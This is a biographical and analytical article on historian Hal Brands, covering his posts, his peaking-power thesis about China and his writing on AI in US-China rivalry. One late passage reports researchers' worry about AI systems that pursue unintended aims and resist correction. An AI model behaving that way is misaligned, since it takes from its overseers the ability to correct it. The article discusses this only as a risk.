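# Hal Brands: career, books and writing on artificial intelligence in great-power rivalry

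## Career: Yale, Duke, the Pentagon, Johns Hopkins, AEI and Bloomberg

Hal Brands (born 1983) is an American historian of US foreign policy. He holds the Henry A. Kissinger chair in global affairs at Johns Hopkins University's graduate school of international relations, the School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), and is a senior fellow at a Washington think tank, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). He also writes a column for Bloomberg Opinion. His books and articles deal mainly with how the United States has used its power since the Second World War and with great-power rivalry, the sustained competition between the strongest states for security, influence and the power to set international rules. By 2026 his work on that subject also covered artificial intelligence, in an edited volume, *Geopolitics of AI*, and a series of columns.

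In addition to his university posts, Brands has worked in the Pentagon, drafted a report for a commission that Congress set up, and advised the State Department. This mix is common in Washington, where professors go into government for a year or two and think tanks give them a platform when they leave. The same person may therefore help make a policy, study it and then judge it in print.

### Stanford, Yale and Duke

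Hal Brands, the son of the historian H. W. Brands, earned a BA in history and political science at Stanford in 2005 and a PhD in history at Yale in 2009. The dates come from Brookings' profile *Hal Brands* and the subjects from Duke University's faculty page *Hal Brands*. Yale gave his dissertation two prizes, one for the best dissertation in the humanities and one for the best in a field of history outside the United States and Europe. It became his second book, *Latin America's Cold War* (2010). His first, on American foreign policy after the Cold War, came out in 2008.

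Before Duke, Brands was a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit outside Washington that conducts studies for the Defense Department. He joined Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy in July 2010 as an assistant professor and later became an associate professor. He was also affiliated with Duke's program in American grand strategy and served on an advisory board on the same subject at the RAND Corporation, a research organization with long ties to the US military.

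None of the twelve publications that Duke selected as representative of Brands's work is mainly about China. They deal with arms control in the 1960s, with Brazil, Guatemala and Mexico, and with Saddam Hussein. Brands and David Palkki wrote two articles tracing Saddam's views of Israel and the United States. According to the summary in Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Hal Brands*, one of them rejects the "green light" theory, which holds that Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 because Washington had seemed to permit it. The network also lists Brands's opinion pieces from 2007 onward, and many of the early ones are about Mexican drug gangs. So Brands later came to the rivalry with China, and then to AI, as a historian of American strategy without training in Chinese studies or technology.

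### The Pentagon, 2015–16

Brands was on leave from Duke in 2015–16, and Brookings dates his fellowship at the Council on Foreign Relations to the same year. He held an International Affairs Fellowship, a program that the Council, a membership organization and think tank that publishes *Foreign Affairs*, has run since 1967. According to *CFR Welcomes Visiting Fellows* (2018), the Council's visiting fellowships aim to produce more "scholar-practitioners", people who know foreign policy from both research and practice. Of the seventeen fellows announced in *CFR Welcomes 2026–27 Class of Visiting Fellows*, eight will spend the year at the Council and the rest will go elsewhere, including to government.

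Brands was special assistant to the secretary of defense for strategic planning from 2015 to 2016, according to a Government of Canada speaker's biography from about 2020 and bepress' author page *Hal Brands*. The dates suggest that the fellowship led to the job, though neither Duke nor Brookings says so. The profile *Hal Brands* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, gives the dates as "2016 to 2016", which is almost certainly a mistake.

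A special assistant works on the secretary's own staff and doesn't command troops or manage a large budget. Brands served under Secretary Ash Carter. Strategic planning at the Pentagon means working out which threats the armed forces should prepare for over the coming years and decades, and which forces, weapons and alliances they will need to meet them. The job put Brands, a historian of strategy, close to officials as they made some decisions, but the biographies give only his title, so they don't show how far he influenced any particular one.

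### The Kissinger chair at SAIS

Brands's next academic post was the chair at SAIS, which has campuses in Washington, Bologna and Nanjing. The chair sits in the school's Henry A. Kissinger Center for Global Affairs, which dates from 2016. A SAIS press text, reposted by Public Diplomacy Press and Blog Review (2018), describes the center's field as "historically-informed strategy and statecraft", which is close to a description of Brands's own work. The student newspaper, the Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), quoted an email that called the donation behind the center the biggest in SAIS's history and credited it with about 12 new professors. The historian Niall Ferguson was among the recruits.

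The biographies don't give the year Brands moved to SAIS. He moved after his 2015–16 leave and no later than the 115th Congress (January 2017 to January 2019), when the House Armed Services Committee listed him as a witness under his SAIS title.

### Lead writer for the defense commission

In January 2018 the Defense Department completed a new National Defense Strategy, the document that sets the Pentagon's priorities. It put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism. Congress ordered an outside panel, the Commission on the National Defense Strategy, to examine the strategy and recommend changes. Brands became the commission's lead writer.

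The commission worked as a kind of audit. The public saw only a summary of the strategy, but the commissioners had access to the whole classified document, as Englund (2019), in *To Provide for the Common Defense The US National Defense Strategy*, explains. They consulted Pentagon leaders, other departments, allied diplomats and officers, and independent experts. The United States Institute of Peace, a body that Congress founded and funds, facilitated the work, as it had for earlier bipartisan reviews of defense policy. The final report came out on 14 November 2018. (A later commission of the same name reported in 2024, and the two are easy to confuse.)

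In *Providing for the Common Defense* (2018), the National Defense Strategy Commission argued that the United States faced "a grave crisis of national security and national defense", with its military advantages eroding while threats grew.

*Providing for the Common Defense* is a consensus report, so it is weak evidence for what Brands alone thought in 2018. It names twelve commissioners, with Eric Edelman and Gary Roughead as co-chairs, and Brands is not one of them. A lead writer's job is to turn the members' deliberations into prose that all of them can sign. Still, worry about a shrinking American lead runs through the books Brands has written alone or with one co-author, and it recurs in the argument about AI.

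The commission also shows how small this professional world is. While co-chairing it, Edelman, a retired ambassador, held positions at SAIS and the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), according to a speaker's biography from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD). Brands had posts at both institutions in those years.

### Think tanks and advisory seats

Brands was a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a think tank that works on defense strategy and the defense budget. In *Congress Protects U.S. Foreign Aid for Now*, CSBA describes its research as independent and focused on the future of defense. Brands was also a senior fellow at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, which lists that post in the past tense.

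By about 2020 Brands had moved from CSBA to AEI, which is larger and also covers domestic policy and economics. AEI is usually described as conservative, as in Satellite Today's *Academic To Be President Of American Enterprise Institute Think Tank* (2008). Biographies differ on his title there. Providence's *Hal Brands* uses "resident scholar", while the Wilson Center's *Hal Brands* uses both "senior fellow" and "scholar". AEI uses "senior fellow", as James Pethokoukis did when he introduced Brands on his AEI podcast in an episode on America's place in a changing world order. The variation probably reflects changes in AEI's labels more than changes in his work.

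Brands has also sat on the Foreign Affairs Policy Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the secretary of state. The Camden Conference's *Hal Brands*, a speaker's biography for a 2025 event, lists him as a current member, but an undated biography from The Wire China describes his membership in the past tense. Most likely, his seat has ended and the conference's page is the older of the two.

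More recently, Brands has joined the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how Washington should compete with Beijing, a subject he also writes about. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to investigate how trade and economic ties with China affect American security. It holds hearings, sends Congress an annual report and recommends laws and executive action. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its twelve members for two-year terms. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, named Brands for a term that ends on 31 December 2026, according to the commission's *Hal Brands*.

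Brands has also held a post at Macro Advisory Partners, a firm that advises companies and investors on geopolitical risk. The commission's biography lists Brands as a senior advisor there, while *Hal Brands*, a page from the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego, gives the title as "managing director", which sounds more senior. Neither page is dated, so Brands may have moved from one title to the other.

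### The column

Brands wrote for general readers long before Bloomberg, and in 2017 was publishing in *Foreign Policy* and on the website *War on the Rocks*. The earliest Bloomberg piece that the Scholars Strategy Network lists, written with Francis Gavin and dated 15 August 2017, is about living with North Korea's nuclear weapons. The pieces became frequent in March 2018, and the Wilson Center describes the column as weekly. The chair and the commission's report also date from 2018, and several of that year's columns sharply criticized President Trump's foreign policy.

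Brands's columns are the best place to see what he thinks at a given moment, because they respond to the week's news and, unlike a commission report, don't need anyone else's agreement. Unlike a book, they are too short to lay out his full case.

AEI also publishes commentary by Brands on its own site. In the five weeks from 13 October 2026, the subjects included Ukraine, Brazil, military drones and, twice, AI, according to AEI's *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict's Future*. A month earlier, Brands wrote *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* for the same site.

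### Grand strategy and the contest over AI

These jobs all involve grand strategy, a state's overall plan for matching its military, economic and diplomatic means to its long-term aims. It is broader than military strategy, which concerns how to fight, and covers a longer period than most foreign policy, which responds to recent events. The standard American example is the plan that took shape under President Truman in the late 1940s to stop Soviet power from spreading without fighting a third world war. The means included the NATO alliance, a large peacetime military and money to rebuild Western Europe, and each was supposed to support the others. Writing for an Army War College readership, Brands has used the Truman and Kissinger years to examine how officials might construct such a plan and why it is so difficult.

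AI is a new source of national power. The United States and China both expect it to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and neither wants to depend on the other for it. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026) argues that their rivalry increasingly depends on chips, computing power, data centers and how well institutions use the technology, and that AI is not a single new weapon.

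Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train and run the most capable AI models. American companies design most of these chips, and a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands and other friendly places make them or build the machines that do. This lets Washington use export controls to limit foreign sales of both the chips and the machines, as it has done since 2022 to slow China's progress. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers have adapted, and given the constraints on their industry and Beijing's priorities, they compete in ways other than racing to build the single most capable model.

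One such line is the open-weight model, an AI model whose parameters (the numbers it learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. Anyone who has the parameters has a working copy of the model. Governments can use export controls to stop chips at a border, but they cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

The largest stake is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. A state with AGI could in principle use it for weapons design, intelligence analysis, scientific research and building better AI, all at once. Reaching AGI a few months before rivals might matter a great deal if they could not close the gap, but it would matter much less if they could soon catch up by copying or through their own research.

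## The books and the argument about great-power rivalry

Brands wrote or edited more than a dozen books between 2008 and 2025. The early ones are histories, mostly of the Cold War. From 2022 onward, he uses that history to argue about China.

In *Latin America's Cold War* (2010), Brands argues that the region's upheavals arose from overlapping local and foreign conflicts, so neither American intervention nor communist subversion alone explains the bloodshed. In *What Good Is Grand Strategy?* (2014), which runs from Truman to George W. Bush, he concludes that grand strategy is very hard to do well but that governments do worse without it. *Making the Unipolar Moment* (2016) traces American dominance in the 1990s to the late 1970s and the 1980s, when officials learned to exploit trends that already favored the United States.

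Brands's next two books were closer to current politics. *American Grand Strategy in the Age of Trump* came out in 2018. In *The Lessons of Tragedy* (2019), he and Charles Edel argued that Americans had forgotten how easily international order collapses. His biography at Cato Unbound, an online journal of debate, also lists three volumes he co-edited, on history in statecraft, the 2007 troop surge in Iraq and the COVID-19 pandemic.

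### Lessons from the Cold War

*The Twilight Struggle* (January 2022) is a history of the Cold War that Brands wrote as a guide to long competition. Its main subject is containment, the American policy of blocking Soviet expansion until the Soviet system weakened from within. In *Hal Brands Thinks China is a Declining Power*, a 2023 interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast, Brands called containment "the best of the bad alternatives". The democracies had tried appeasing Hitler and then had to fight a world war, and containment offered a way to defeat a totalitarian rival without repeating either.

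Critics in the 1940s complained that the policy had no obvious end, would cost a great deal and would force the United States into ugly compromises. Brands concedes these points, and mentions Vietnam and the overthrow of Guatemala's elected government.

One lesson Brands draws for the present is that a government should know what it wants from a rivalry, and "competition" with China only describes the situation. He also sees negotiating with a rival as a way of competing, because it lowers the risk of war and keeps allies and voters on board. Brands thinks a country should choose where to make a stand, but that this is much harder than it sounds. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly left South Korea outside the American defense perimeter. Stalin concluded that Washington probably wouldn't intervene and told North Korea to invade. The United States then fought for a country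 it had mostly written off, because allies elsewhere were watching.

This history is in tension with Brands's next book, which argues that China's leaders don't have time to wait. In Brands's account, containment worked because Soviet leaders thought history was on their side and that they could therefore wait.

### The peaking-power thesis

Brands made that argument with Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, first in articles and then in *Danger Zone: The Coming Conflict with China*, which came out in August 2022. They were arguing against the "Thucydides Trap", the political scientist Graham Allison's name for the idea that war becomes likely as a rising power overtakes the leading one. Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, offered a different mechanism, the peaking-power thesis:

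1. A state whose position improves every year should put off a showdown with the leading power, since it can fight on better terms later.
2. Long, fast growth gives the state a stronger military and larger ambitions. It also gets its people used to prosperity and makes its rivals nervous.
3. Then growth slows for years, or the rivals combine against the state, or both. Its leaders are still strong but expect to be weaker.
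4. They crack down at home and try to take what they can abroad before the chance goes.

*Danger Zone* argues that "the greatest geopolitical catastrophes occur at the intersection of ambition and desperation," a line which Kirkus Reviews quotes in its review.

What counts as a peaking power? In the 2023 interview, Brands said that the economy must grow significantly faster than the world average for at least seven years and then slow significantly. Beckley, in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, sets a different test: growth of at least 3.5 percent a year for a decade, followed by a decade in which the average rate falls by half or more. Beckley finds nearly a dozen great powers that fit over the past 150 years, and says that none of them quietly accepted slower growth. The main cases in the two scholars' writings, joint and separate, are these:

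| Case | What ended the rise | What the state did | War with another great power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1890s | End of the post-Civil War boom | Built a large navy, annexed territory | No |
| Russia, around 1900 | Deep slump | Sent about 170,000 troops into Manchuria | Yes, with Japan |
| Germany, 1914 | Encirclement by Britain, France and Russia | Backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, invaded Belgium | Yes |
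| Japan, 1931–41 | Slow growth, the Depression, then an oil embargo | Seized Manchuria, invaded China, attacked Pearl Harbor | Yes |
| Germany, 1930s | Interwar economic crisis | Conquered neighboring countries | Yes |
| France, from the 1970s | End of the postwar boom | Carried out a dozen military interventions in Africa | No |
| Japan, from the 1970s | End of the postwar boom | Invested heavily abroad, expanded its navy and air force | No |
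| Russia, after 2008 | Fall in oil prices | Pressed its neighbors, annexed Crimea | No |

The argument relies mostly on the cases of Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. By 1914 Russia was adding 470,000 men to its army, and Britain had promised two new battleships for every German one. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, wanted to fight "while we still stand a chance of victory". Japan's economic growth had dropped from 6.1 percent a year between 1904 and 1919 to 1.8 percent in the 1920s. When Roosevelt cut off its oil in 1941, Japan had about a year's supply left and a military lead in the Pacific that American rearmament would soon erase.

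Brands and Beckley see the same pattern in China. Their 2021 article gives these reasons, among others:

- China will lose about 200 million working-age adults between 2020 and 2050 and gain about as many senior citizens.
- Official growth fell from 14 percent in 2007 to 6 percent in 2019. They put the true rate nearer 2 percent, while Beckley's own paper has it at roughly half the official figure.
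- Debt exceeded 300 percent of GDP before the pandemic.
- Japan, India, Australia and others are arming or drawing closer to Washington.

Brands and Beckley expect the military balance to tilt further toward China in the late 2020s, when the Pentagon has to retire old ships and aircraft. They think this will strongly tempt China to use force against Taiwan within the decade, though they don't expect it to rampage across Asia as Japan did in the 1930s and 1940s.

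This argument leads to a policy of urgent, short-term action. Beckley wants missile launchers, armed drones and smart mines near Taiwan now, and would cut spending on aircraft carriers to pay for them if necessary. He also wants rich democracies to help one another when China uses trade to punish one of them, and to tighten export controls on key technologies. He would not campaign for regime change, impose a full technological embargo or try to stop most of China's overseas building projects. If the United States gets through the 2020s, the rivalry continues at lower risk, and the patient approach of *The Twilight Struggle* applies again.

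### Objections to the historical cases

Half the cases in the table ended in a great-power war. Every peaking power expanded, which is not very surprising because "expansion" covers everything from buying foreign raw-materials firms to bombing Pearl Harbor. Beckley (2023), in *The Dangers of Peak China*, accepts that the real question is how such states expand, and gives two conditions that make violence more likely: closed foreign markets, and an autocratic government with close ties to big industry. Japan faced closed markets in the 1930s and open ones in the 1970s, and behaved very differently. This answer is sensible, but it means that a slowdown alone doesn't predict war.

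Some of the cases also fit the argument badly. Germany in 1914 was troubled more by encirclement than by a slump, and Beckley's paper on slowdowns uses interwar Germany instead. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 fits even worse, because Russia was the peaking power but Japan, which Brands and Beckley describe as steadily rising in those years, struck first. If Japan attacked because it had to act before Russia finished its railway to the Pacific, then a closing military window explains the war without any need for an economic peak.

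They also wrote in their 2021 article that Putin invaded two neighbors in response to the slowdown after 2008. One of the two must be Georgia, but Russia invaded it in August 2008, before the financial crisis pushed Russia's economy into recession.

In Responsible Statecraft's *What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* (2022), a reviewer who has taught a college course on the politics of the world wars objects that Brands and Beckley present the explanation of 1914 and 1941 that suits them as fact. The reviewer says scholars have many others, several of which have little to do with fear of decline. Brands gave his best answer in the 2023 interview, though he wasn't replying to this review. He said leaders in Berlin and Tokyo understood the risks quite well and took them because the alternatives looked worse. The Moltke quotation is good evidence that fear of decline was one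 motive, but it can't show that this fear was the main one.

In *Decline and Retrenchment*, Thompson, Haynes and colleagues (2012) debated an earlier article by Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent on the "surprising success" of great powers that pull back. Beckley distinguishes declining states, which often have to cut commitments to stay solvent, from peaking states, which are still growing and have the means to gamble. The distinction makes sense in theory but may be visible only afterward. Brands, for example, dates the Soviet economic peak to 1969 or 1970 and calls that a best guess in hindsight.

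The Soviet Union is also the hardest case for the thesis, because it peaked but never attacked the United States or its main allies. Brands gives two reasons. American troops and nuclear guarantees left no doubt that Washington would fight for Western Europe, whereas Germany in 1914 could hope that Britain would stay out. Reagan also offered Moscow arms control and a place in the world economy if it changed course. This may be the most useful part of Brands's case, because it implies that policy can affect whether a peaking power goes to war.

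### Has China peaked, and do its leaders think so?

Oriana Skylar Mastro and Derek Scissors answered the thesis in *China Hasn’t Reached the Peak of Its Power*, published in Foreign Affairs in August 2022, the month *Danger Zone* came out. They agree that China's economy will eventually decline, but they expect it to do so slowly. By their measure, China's debt at the end of 2019 was 263 percent of GDP, only slightly higher than the American 255 percent. China had also built its military on about a third of what the United States spends, so slower growth would not necessarily weaken its forces. They are certain that China will be stronger militarily in 2035 than it was in 2022, and leaders who expect that can wait.

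Brands accepts much of this. He said in 2023 that countries don't peak in every respect at once, and that China's military would keep gaining on America's for at least eight or nine years. Medeiros (2024) uses the same distinction against the thesis in *The Delusion of Peak China*, arguing that a country can peak economically and still gain military and diplomatic weight. The two sides largely agree about China's forces but disagree about whether Chinese leaders feel that time is against them.

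Mastro and Scissors cite computer analyses of Chinese political and military writings that found no "now or never" thinking. In *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet*, Hass (2024) draws on private talks with Chinese officials and experts, most of whom think America is the one in decline. Xi Jinping told American executives in March 2024 that China would not peak. On the other side, Beckley points to government documents and elite statements that tie expansion abroad to economic trouble, and to internal speeches in which Xi warned of a Soviet-style collapse.

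Xi's public confidence proves little because, as Medeiros notes, he would probably hide any doubts even from colleagues. But hidden doubts wouldn't be enough to support Brands and Beckley's argument, which requires China's leaders to feel panic. Leaders can worry about the party's survival without believing that China must act by 2030. On the published evidence, the critics have the stronger case on this point.

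The political scientist Daniel Drezner liked *Danger Zone* but found it light on theory, and wanted to know how its predictions differ from those of the older view that power transitions cause wars. *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (Beckley 2023), published a year after the book, gives a fuller academic version of the argument. Mastro and Scissors see a practical difference between an anxious China and a confident one. Both would press Taiwan hard, but a confident China could back down after a setback and try again later. They therefore want Washington to prepare equally for a war in 2027 and one in 2037, and warn against quick fixes that would leave it weaker for the later one.

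*Danger Zone* sketches a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2025, according to Publishers Weekly. No invasion came that year, but this is little evidence against the book's argument, because the invasion was a scenario and the period that most worries Brands and Beckley runs to the end of the decade.

The remedy could also bring on the war. Drezner wanted much more on this and quotes an acknowledgment in the book that American success could make a frightened Communist Party less predictable. Hass worries that officials who expect China to lash out will read every Chinese move as preparation for war and answer in kind. He cites the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, who finds that China's leaders rarely if ever start wars to distract from trouble at home, but do react more harshly to outside pressure at such times, as they did against India in 1962. Beckley's answer is to combine deterrence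 with reassurance, but Beijing can doubt reassurance more easily than it can overlook missile launchers near Taiwan.

### Primacy and restraint

Brands supports American primacy, a grand strategy in which the United States keeps a clear lead in military power and uses it, through alliances and troops abroad, to uphold international order. Brands also edited *The New Makers of Modern Strategy* (2023), the third in a series of collections that began in 1943. Its essays run from the ancient world to the digital age, too wide a range for the book to defend any one policy.

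*The Eurasian Century* (January 2025) presents the two world wars, the Cold War and today's rivalry as struggles to keep aggressive states from dominating Eurasia. Brands starts from a 1904 warning by the British geographer Halford Mackinder about the power that could come from controlling the Eurasian interior. In his view, the United States has to be what Brands calls an "ordering power". Pethokoukis used that phrase to introduce a conversation about the Trump administration's retreat from the role.

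Brands used the Cold War analogy in the title of an edited volume, *Lessons from the New Cold War* (Brands, 2025). Its contributors cover semiconductors, the nuclear balance, spying and alliances, and ask where Washington is succeeding and where it is falling short. The Responsible Statecraft reviewer had already called the Cold War a false guide that invites overstretch and provocation. Brands has never claimed the two rivalries are the same. China trades with everyone, its economy is far more dynamic than the Soviet one was, and the world of 1946 was much more chaotic than today's. But he thinks the United States is already containing China in some fields, such as advanced chips and the military balance in the western Pacific.

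The case for primacy rests heavily on Germany and Japan, which had both wrecked their regions before 1945. Brands argues that American protection then gave them security and access to markets, and reassured their neighbors enough to let the two countries recover. Without that protection, he argues, the old fears would return. Thomas Wright, whom The American Conservative's *The Wisdom of Retrenchment* quotes at length, predicts that a pullback would unsettle Europe and Asia, spread nuclear weapons and make a major war more likely. The article replies that supporters of primacy never count the instability that primacy itself causes.

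Advocates of restraint want fewer military commitments and a much higher bar for using force. Scholars at the Cato Institute (2019), a libertarian think tank, want the United States to engage the world through diplomacy, trade and cultural exchange, and to fight only as a last resort for vital interests. Defense Priorities, another think tank that favors restraint, defines those interests narrowly as the country's territory, population and freedom to govern itself. The title of *Competing Visions of Restraint* (Priebe, Schuessler and colleagues, 2024) suggests that restrainers don't all want the same thing. Some would still concentrate American power where it matters most, an approach RealClearWire (2025) presents as central to a workable strategy.

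Like the restrainers, Brands wants the United States to choose where it fights, and he thinks Truman was right to stay out of China's civil war. They disagree most over Taiwan, which is hard to fit into Defense Priorities' list of vital interests. Beckley argues that Taiwan's fall would destroy the credibility of American alliances in East Asia. Brands draws the same lesson from Korea, that a place can matter because of what allies conclude when it falls. Restrainers have to show either that Japan and South Korea would still trust American commitments if Taiwan fell, or that the United States would be safe even if they didn't.

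## How AI entered the work, and what Brands argues

Brands came to AI late, through work on semiconductors and the rivalry with China. None of the books up to *The Eurasian Century* (January 2025) has AI as its main subject. In the earlier work, technology is one area of competition among several, as semiconductors are in *Lessons from the New Cold War*. Some earlier columns may touch on AI. In the AEI interview on America's place in the world, in late 2025, Brands told Pethokoukis that he had done "a little bit of writing" on where AGI might lead.

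### The column of August 2025

In July 2025 the Trump administration published a 23-page AI plan, promising lighter regulation, more data centers and continued export controls. The president said the goal was technological dominance that nobody could challenge. Three days later China published a 13-point plan that dealt more with who would write the international rules for AI than with the technology itself.

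On 12 August, Brands (2025) discussed both plans in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*. He started from the general historical claim that the country that leads in an era's key technologies "tends to set that era's rules".

The claim has exceptions. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914 and the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but neither went on to set the rules. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a country rich enough to lead in technology can usually afford a navy as well. Brands improved the claim in the AEI interview a few months later, adding that a country must also turn its inventions into gains across the whole economy, as Britain did in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth. This condition explains the Soviet case, but Germany's is harder to explain. It also means that a country can build the best AI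 model and still lose if the rest of its economy doesn't benefit.

According to *Why the US Is Falling Behind in the AI Power Race*, Asia Business Daily's English version of the whole column, Brands put the United States ahead in the most advanced AI. American officials estimated the lead at up to two years, but DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were closing in on OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Brands's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because most of the column is about how the United States could lose its lead.

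Brands thought China was better placed to put AI to use. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre had written in *Foreign Affairs* that China was bringing robots and heavy automation into factories that were already among the world's best. The Communist Party also uses AI to tighten its control at home, and it can direct private companies in ways that Washington can't. Beijing is spreading Chinese technology and standards in developing countries through the Digital Silk Road, its program for building digital infrastructure abroad.

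Chinese companies also do especially well with open-weight models, which startups find easier to adapt. Once a startup in Nairobi or Jakarta has built its product on a Chinese model, it may keep using that model even if a somewhat better American one becomes available. China could therefore win a large share of the world market without ever having the most advanced models.

Brands treated state direction as an advantage for China, which is debatable. A government with the power to make companies adopt AI could also make them adopt the wrong thing, and his book *The Twilight Struggle* is about the Cold War, which the Soviet Union lost with a state-run economy.

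In the column, Brands also criticized the agreements Trump had signed that spring with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to bring the two countries into the American AI industry and build large data centers there. He thought the agreements could work out well, but worried that China might get indirect access to the newest chips and that Iran might attack the data centers with missiles and drones. A Chinese company can rent time on a chip in a foreign data center instead of importing one, so export controls on chips depend partly on how closely the host country watches the data centers' customers. The danger from Iran wasn't remote, since by August 2026 the American Enterprise Institute was publishing an interview with Brands titled *Not Losing the Iran War*.

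### Chips for China

Brands's main complaint in August 2025 was that Trump was giving up the chip controls. Trump wanted a trade deal with Beijing and had put plans to tighten the controls on hold. The administration had also made Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips, hand over part of what they earned from advanced chip sales to China. Brands thought this created a bad incentive, since Washington now collects more money when the companies sell more to China.

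Trump's aides replied that such sales increase American market share and influence. A related argument is that Chinese companies will never develop good chips of their own if they depend on American ones. In the AEI interview, Brands called this "sort of laughable" given the past fifteen years of Chinese industrial policy.

The disagreement is about whether Beijing would still fund a domestic chip industry if American chips were freely on sale. If it would, the sales just give Chinese developers more computing power in the meantime. Brands has the stronger argument, because China's push to make its own chips began well before the American controls of 2022. But the controls do give Chinese companies another reason to buy from domestic suppliers, which may speed up the growth of the industry Washington wants to hold back.

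As evidence that the controls work, Brands noted that even Chinese companies admit the controls have delayed them. That is some evidence, though companies that want the chips have a reason to complain. He also cited Ben Buchanan, a former National Security Council official, who warned that looser rules would let China buy what it needs for cyber warfare and drone attacks.

Before the interview, around the time he met Xi in South Korea, Trump had backed away from the boldest proposals to loosen the controls. Brands welcomed this but said that the controls had been frozen for most of Trump's presidency and had been loosened in one case, for the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within American limits. He argued that this was because Trump cares so much about the trade balance that he overvalues things like Chinese purchases of soybeans. Brands thought that many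 of the first-term controls were likewise something to bargain with.

Chip controls address only part of the problem Brands describes. They can limit how many large models Chinese companies train and how many users those companies can serve. They won't help American factories or shipyards adopt AI faster, and Brands proposes no remedy for that in the August column.

### AGI and the limits of a historian's expertise

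Brands told Pethokoukis that "I am not competent to assess some of the technical claims" about AGI, and declined to judge whether robots will kill everyone ten years from now. He grouped AI with quantum technology, synthetic biology and advanced robotics as technologies that could make a country much more productive if it masters them and spreads them through its economy. He stressed the "could" because in many cases their value was still unproven.

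Brands also doubted that the AI race has a single finish line. The idea has some basis, because the first country to build nuclear weapons gained a large military advantage. But countries are competing to reach AGI and, separately, to make AI useful at scale in their economies and arms industries. Brands thought the United States was doing well in the first contest and was less sure about the second.

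Pethokoukis asked Brands how much time the Pentagon should spend on AGI scenarios. Brands said "a ton of time" for scenarios in which states use AI as a tool of national power. He argued that even a modest chance of a large economic and military payoff would justify as much intellectual effort as the United States once put into understanding nuclear weapons.

Brands was more guarded about scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. He argued that governments should take them seriously but not let them get in the way of competing, because other countries will move ahead whatever the United States does. His September 2026 column on slowing AI down makes Chinese restraint a condition for doing so. But if a modest chance of a large benefit calls for an effort on the nuclear scale, a modest chance of losing control would seem to call for one too.

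Part of Brands's answer is that many of the doomsday scenarios rest on a poor understanding of international politics and a misreading of the Cold War. Brands didn't explain the misreading, but mentioned runaway escalation, crises and autonomous weapons. A historian can contribute on those subjects, since the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads and went through several frightening crises without fighting each other directly. But AI researchers who worry about loss of control often mean AI systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend and that resist correction. Cold War history is little help in judging how likely that is, because missiles had no aims of their own.

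### *Geopolitics of AI*

Brands's largest project on the subject, *Geopolitics of AI* (Brands, 2026), came out on 21 July 2026. It collects eighteen chapters by various contributors, and Brands wrote the first and last. The bookseller Wordery lists it as a 328-page book from Johns Hopkins University Press that also examines the influence of politics on technology, including how rivalry between major powers will affect what researchers work on, how governments regulate AI and which international norms take hold.

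The book opens with "Technological revolutions make geopolitical revolutions." This claim is stronger than the one in the 2025 column, where the leading country only "tends" to set the rules. In a review on the Peace Research Institute Oslo's website, Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University writes that the chapters are about whether AI will follow the same pattern as steam, steel and the atom.

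Those precedents have different implications for AI. Steam and steel changed the balance of power over decades, as countries built railways, factories and ships. The atomic bomb changed it within weeks in 1945, but the American monopoly lasted only four years. If AI turns out to be like steam, the countries that use it most widely will gain the most. If it is more like the bomb, the first country to develop it will gain a large advantage, though perhaps not for long.

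Brands's thesis, as Alnajar quotes it, is that ideas of stability inherited from the Cold War "conceal strategic traps" and that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage".

Strategic stability means that no rival has a strong reason to strike first or to escalate a crisis. The best-known Cold War approach to it was mutual vulnerability. Each superpower kept enough missiles in submarines and hardened silos to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither could gain by attacking. Many strategists concluded that a state shouldn't try to get too far ahead. If one side built defenses that could stop most of its rival's missiles, the rival might feel it had to act while its missiles could still get through. American and Soviet negotiators followed this reasoning in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defenses.

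Alnajar doesn't list the ideas that Brands rejects, but they probably include mutual vulnerability and the advice against getting too far ahead, which are close to the opposite of stability through American advantage. Similar ideas have supporters in the debate over AI, including Michael Mazarr. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, he worries about what the United States or China would do if it thought the other was about to build AI that performs thousands of tasks as well as humans or much better. He proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

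AI differs from missiles in ways that could support Brands's view that such ideas are traps. Satellites could count silos, but they can't show how capable a model on a server is, so a promise to stay level would be hard to check. A missile force could deter an enemy that had a better one, whereas a state whose AI speeds up its own AI research might gain a permanent lead. If a country held back to reassure its rival, the rival could use the time to overtake it.

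Brands's explanation of why the declining Soviet Union never attacked fits this too, since he gives much of the credit to American strength. But he also credits Reagan's offer of arms control. And if a lead in AGI could become permanent, the state that is behind has more reason to act early, which is the kind of pressure the peaking-power thesis describes.

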